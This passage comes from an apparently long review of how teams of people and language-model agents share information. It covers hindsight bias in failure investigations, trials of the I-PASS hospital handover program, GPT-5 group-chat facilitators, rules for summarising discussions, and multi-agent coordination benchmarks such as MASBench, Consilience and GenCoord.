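Investigators know the outcome, so they can identify the decisive fact more easily than the people involved could at the time. The AWACS crew had many aircraft to follow, and the orbiter's navigators had uncertain tracking data. A message that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many that somebody could have sent. Reading agent logs has the same problem. Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to label each team's behaviour, and gave it the program's final results before the logs. They required a direct quotation for every positive label and instructed the model not to reason backwards from the result, but this may not have removed the bias completely.

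Failures also don't show how often the same behaviour is harmless. Suppose that a controller forgets to pass on a fact on 300 of 1,000 flights, and that one of those 300 flights ends in an accident. An investigation of the accident would find the forgotten message, but not the 299 flights on which forgetting one did no harm. Neither official report compares the accident with a representative set of flights or missions in which people made similar mistakes without an accident. The 50 failed runs in *CooperBench* have the same limitation, because successful pairs may also have left questions unanswered or broken promises.

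Classifying a failure also takes judgement. The board's report supports describing the orbiter's loss as a programming error, a failure to test the software or a failure to communicate. The board listed eight contributing causes besides the wrong unit, but it couldn't measure how much each one mattered, because nobody can fly the mission again with only one of them changed. Causes are easier to test when events repeat. Hospitals hand over patients every day, for example, so researchers can compare what happens with and without a handover checklist.

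## Trials of remedies

Hospitals have tried handover checklists on a large scale. One of these, I-PASS, is a routine for doctors handing patients to a colleague at the end of a shift. The departing doctor covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situational awareness with contingency plans (for example, what to do if a fever returns). The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back, a step called synthesis by receiver (the final S). In the notation of the first section, this step supplies K_A(K_B(φ)), because the departing doctor can hear whether the incoming doctor has understood.

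*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares nine hospitals before and after they adopted the program, across 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4). Unpreventable harm hardly changed, so it is less likely that the later patients were just less ill. But as The Hospitalist (2015) points out, a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. The hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same period, and only six of the nine had a significant fall in errors. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the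 effect of the checklist alone is unknown.

A later study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), covered 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handovers that regularly included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the major harm from bad handovers that doctors reported fell from 1.7 to 0.9 cases per year of work. The harm figures are weaker evidence than those from 2014, because the doctors in the programme reported the harm themselves. Only 58.6% of them responded, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that provides I-PASS training, although statisticians with no involvement in the company analysed the data.

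A randomised trial of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina found no reduction in preventable harm. The units switched to the routine at randomly assigned times. CN-Healthcare's *在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021) reports 60.4 preventable harm events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the programme, although staff followed the routine much more closely after the switch. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.74 to 1.34. A 30% fall, as in the 2014 study, would be a ratio of 0.70, so the result is evidence against an effect that large in these units but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

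Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) likewise found, in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, that eight of nine measures of handover content were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports that content also improved in a Sudanese hospital. Staff using I-PASS therefore pass on facts fairly reliably, but the evidence that this protects patients is mixed.

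I-PASS takes little time per patient but a lot of work to introduce. The 32 hospitals had 18 months of outside coaching and an average of 25 senior doctors each to support the programme. *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* gives two or three years as the usual time needed to introduce it, and *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* lists keeping staff to the routine as its most evident limitation. But because the same headings apply to every patient, the departing doctor doesn't have to work out which facts a colleague lacks, and doctors can easily change partners as long as both have had the training.

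### Facilitators for group chats

Forced disclosure, the two-stage exchange and bonuses for sharing have all led some language models to share more facts, but people decide for themselves what to mention. Córdova and colleagues tested whether a language model that did not know the answer could help people pool facts. In their study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post.

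The experimenters randomly assigned groups to a shared facilitator that wrote to everyone, a private facilitator for each member, or no facilitator. When new messages appeared in the chat, GPT-5, acting as the facilitator, scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the facts so far, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against the group's favourite. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message for that intervention.

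| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts disclosed about the best candidate (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Members who saw an opposing argument | – | 56% | 76% |
| Members who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |

The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with either kind of facilitator. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so a benefit is likely but its size is uncertain. The trial can't show which type of message helped, because GPT-5 chose each one to suit the conversation. For example, groups that received an opposing argument had usually agreed quickly.

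Better disclosure probably explains only part of the improvement. Groups with a shared facilitator disclosed 0.6 more private facts than groups without one, but the increase of 0.2 with private facilitators could be due to chance. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and both kinds of facilitator made unanimous votes much more common. Some groups may have improved because a member who had found the answer persuaded the others. In an earlier trial by Alsobay and colleagues, a language-model facilitator increased sharing but did not reliably improve decisions.

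The facilitators had no access to the candidates' ratings, which is useful when the ratings are confidential. But the shared facilitator had a list of the topics each member held, and few meetings start with such a list. The full list may be unnecessary, because groups with private facilitators did equally well, and each private facilitator had only its own member's topics. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that private facilitators told each member something different.

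The task was easier than many hidden-profile tasks because each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one member started with the right one. Each group was made up of strangers who met once. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, mostly because somebody never voted, so the results may not apply to groups that lose members during a task.

### What to keep in a summary

A summary written for a decision-maker can leave out facts that came up in the discussion. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* tests two plausible rules for what to keep. One keeps the claims made by the fewest agents, and the other keeps claims about the decision criteria.

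In one task, a hospital has to choose a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. Eight of the twelve facts concern these criteria:

- **Ostrava:** It offers the lowest price, passed its last safety audit and sends engineers within four hours, but one batch of its scanners failed an earlier safety test.
- **Hallum:** It passed every safety inspection and answered 90% of repair calls within two hours, but it took nine days over urgent calls and raised its invoices by 11%.

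If each strength counts +1 and each weakness −1, Ostrava scores 2 and Hallum 0. Five of the eight facts help Ostrava (its three strengths and Hallum's two weaknesses), and the other three help Hallum. Suppose each of the five facts for Ostrava is known to only one agent, while every agent knows the three for Hallum. A rule that keeps the rarest facts first preserves the case for Ostrava. If the facts for Hallum are private instead, the same rule keeps those first and may drop much of the case for Ostrava. Selecting facts by relevance can't distinguish the two sides, because all eight are relevant.

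The experimenters varied who knew what in 60 such tasks without changing the facts. A separate decision-maker then received a memory with room for about 60% of the text. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, keeping the rarest facts led to the right answer in 90 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, but this fell to 18 to 40% when the pattern was reversed. Averaged over all arrangements, keeping the rarest facts did no better for Qwen2.5-7B than keeping facts at random (64.0% against 64.5%).

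Keeping relevant facts first averaged higher, at 72.6%. But in the classic hidden profile it scored 22 points lower than keeping rare facts, because it let the misleading shared facts back in. A filter that identified relevant facts perfectly did just as badly.

Notes that listed the agents who had stated each fact caused a further problem, because the decision-maker gave extra weight to facts with many names. Given all the facts from a hidden profile, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 72.8% with the names and 97.2% without them. The names added no evidence here, because the experimenters had given the shared facts to everyone. In a real team, several people may have confirmed a fact independently, and the number of names would then be useful.

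All these results come from scripted discussions in which every fact comes up. In free discussions of HiddenBench tasks, the choice of summary made no detectable difference. The table shows how often the decision-maker was right, depending on the information it had.

| Model | No notes | Full transcript | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 22.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 33.8% | 61.5% |
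| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 35.9% | 25.6% | 89.7% |

Without notes, the models did about as well as random guessing among three options. They did worse with the transcript because the agents had rarely stated their private facts, which left mostly the misleading shared ones. DeepSeek's agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full, although this count relies on text matching and probably misses paraphrases. When agents were prompted to state their evidence before recommending anything, Llama's accuracy with the transcript rose by 31 points, but Qwen's did not clearly change.

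A short memory saves tokens, and because a single reader makes the decision, the sender doesn't have to work out who needs which information. But a rule based on rarity can go from very good to very bad when the misleading facts in a new task are privately held.

### Memory, protocol and routing

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds several remedies one at a time. In its scheduling task, five agents must find a 20-minute meeting slot that suits everyone. Each agent sees only its own calendar and may not disclose all of it. Every message goes to the whole group, so agents don't choose recipients.

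In the basic version, agents negotiate in free text. The memory version gives each agent a structured record of its free times and of the slots the group has considered or rejected. The protocol then divides the negotiation into a rough search, a round of proposals and a vote. The table gives success rates, with the average number of message tokens in brackets.

| Model | Free text | Memory | Memory and protocol |
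|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% (418) | 38.0% (572) | 63.0% (905) |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% (515) | 40.0% (1,168) | 63.5% (1,044) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17.0% (999) | 36.5% (1,805) | 62.5% (933) |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0% (1,116) | 2.0% (1,763) | 42.0% (2,942) |

DeepSeek's success rate nearly tripled, with about twice as much message text. The text counts exclude the agents' private reasoning, so the total amount of text they generated is unknown. The main comparison also doesn't include a protocol without memory, so the last 25 points of the gain may depend on the memory record.

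Routing matters in a second task, in which four to eight agents collect resources on a grid. Each agent sees only nearby squares and can message one teammate at a time. In random routing, software picks the recipient at random, while gated routing uses a separate step to decide whether a message is necessary and, if so, who should get it. Scores are relative to a reference score of 100 for each map, again with message tokens in brackets.

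| Setting | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, no messages | 18.6 | 38.7 |
| Memory, no messages | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Memory, random routing | 54.2 (3,581) | 53.2 (4,927) |
| Memory, gated routing | 59.0 (2,527) | 59.8 (3,548) |
| Memory, random routing, protocol | 56.4 (3,312) | 57.4 (3,787) |
| Memory, gated routing, protocol | 60.1 (1,857) | 62.1 (2,167) |

DeepSeek gained 32 points just from remembering what its agents had seen, three times as much as from all communication. Messages to random teammates helped DeepSeek a little and had no effect on Qwen-Plus. Across the four models tested, gated routing scored 2.4 to 6.6 points higher than random routing and used 28 to 36% fewer tokens. This supports the idea that misrouted messages waste a budget, but the gate also changes how often agents write. A test with the same number of messages in both conditions would isolate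 the effect of the choice of recipient.

The protocols would not transfer easily. A vote on time slots is no use for collecting resources, so Chu and colleagues wrote a different protocol for each task. On a sample of the scheduling tasks, DeepSeek agents succeeded in 55% with the tailored protocol, compared with 40% with CAMEL and 38% with AgentVerse, both general-purpose frameworks.

### When to keep talking

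Naming a safety lead gives one agent the job of checking the whole result. Consilience, the controller that Babu and colleagues built, gives a program the job of managing the discussion. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. The program then measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated known facts, whether it added new evidence, and how long the conversation has become. It also calculates a score for premature consensus:

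P = p* × (1 − G) if p* > 0.70, G < 0.30 and t < K + 2, and otherwise P = 0

where p* is the average probability of the leading option, G is the new evidence in the last message on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the round and K is the number of options. Suppose that a group with three options gives its favourite 80% in round 2, and the last message scored 0.1 for new evidence. P is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the discussion continues.

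The simplest version of the controller follows fixed rules. If the group is confident without much evidence, it prompts the agent whose view differs most to test the favourite. If members disagree, it prompts the same agent to explain why. If the conversation is repetitive, it prompts the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if the favourite is strong, disagreement is low and P is zero.

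On HiddenBench, this version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with about 27% for discussions in a fixed order and 70% for agents that had all the facts and didn't talk. The controller may explain the gain, but so may the Consilience prompt, which labels the facts that only the agent can see and instructs it to share relevant evidence. Agents in the standard HiddenBench discussion get no such labels, and GPT-4.1 did better there when agents were simply told that their facts differed. The labels also give agents information about who knows what, which a real team may lack.

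Stopping too early can reduce accuracy. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the program chose at random among actions that had passed its checks. Versions that could call a vote stopped after three to five rounds on average and were right about 64% of the time, compared with 83% for versions that couldn't call one and continued for nearly ten rounds. Random choice probably exaggerates this difference, because the rule-based version reached 91% with the same model when it followed its own rules.

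Babu and colleagues also provide a statistical guarantee. Before acting, the program tries every available action on a copy of the conversation and measures how far the proposed action falls short of the best one. It replaces the proposal if the shortfall exceeds a limit calculated from earlier conversations. At least a chosen share of proposals, such as 90%, should stay within the limit. But the program measures the shortfall with its own mixture of signals, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the group's answer is right. The guarantee also applies to only one round at a time, and changing the model or prompt requires recalculating the limit.

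With four agents and four possible actions, these trials require four messages and 16 sets of probabilities per round, instead of one message and four sets. The benefit seems small, since the rule-based version averaged 82.4% without the check and 83.0% with it, apparently on somewhat different sets of tasks.

Consilience as a whole also gained less on a set of travel-planning tasks, where the rule-based version averaged 65% and ordinary discussion averaged 50%. A version that used a small trained network to choose actions gained only 1 point there.

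### Promises that software can check

The programming agents in *CooperBench* couldn't check whether a partner had kept its promises. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns each message into a proposed division of work, and software checks whether both agents carry it out.

In the main example, two agents in Minecraft have to deliver a crafting table. Agent A can see the order, and agent B can see which of them is supposed to make the table. A should hand over planks if B is making the table, or the finished table if A is making it.

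If the two cases are equally likely, A can succeed at most half the time without hearing from B. Both look the same to A, so it must use the same rule in both. Let q be the probability that this rule leads A to hand over planks, and r the probability that it leads A to hand over a table. A can do only one of these, so q + r is at most 1, and

chance of success = ½q + ½r ≤ ½

Better reasoning can't raise this limit, but a truthful yes-or-no message from B can raise it to 100%. If n equally likely cases each require a different action, the limit without a message is 1/n, or one in twelve for a warehouse robot guessing among twelve shelves.

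A GenCoord message lists the sender's own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. For example, A might offer to hand over planks if B then makes the table and puts it in a chest. B's software can accept, reject or make a counteroffer, such as asking A to make the table first. This can reveal an ignored partner constraint before either agent acts on the proposal. Once the two sets of steps fit together, A has to give B the planks. B has to carry out its own steps only after the software confirms that the planks are in B's inventory.

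In these tasks, the method mainly saved time. A small local model completed all 128 test tasks both with GenCoord's compact notation and through conversation, but the notation needed 79 tokens instead of 266 and cut the median time to reach an agreement from 7.1 seconds to 2.3. When the same fields were in JSON, a common data format with longer labels, the process took about as long as conversation, so the saving came from the short notation and not from structure alone. Committing to several steps at once also raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

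Agents can also fulfill commitments that are based on wrong information. When Zhu and colleagues reversed B's reply about who should make the table, DeepSeek made 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled all of them, but never completed the original task. With correct replies, it succeeded in 87% of trials.

GenCoord assumes that the agents know whom to ask, share a list of skills and choose between two known ways of dividing the work. Zhu and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, with reliable messages and an environment that didn't change unexpectedly. A new partner may be easier to accommodate than a new task, because a simple program can carry out a complete request without a language model. Writing such a request is harder when the partner doesn't know how the task is structured. Receivers completed 456 test cases when software wrote the instructions, but without further training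 the small model wrote complete instructions only 43% of the time.
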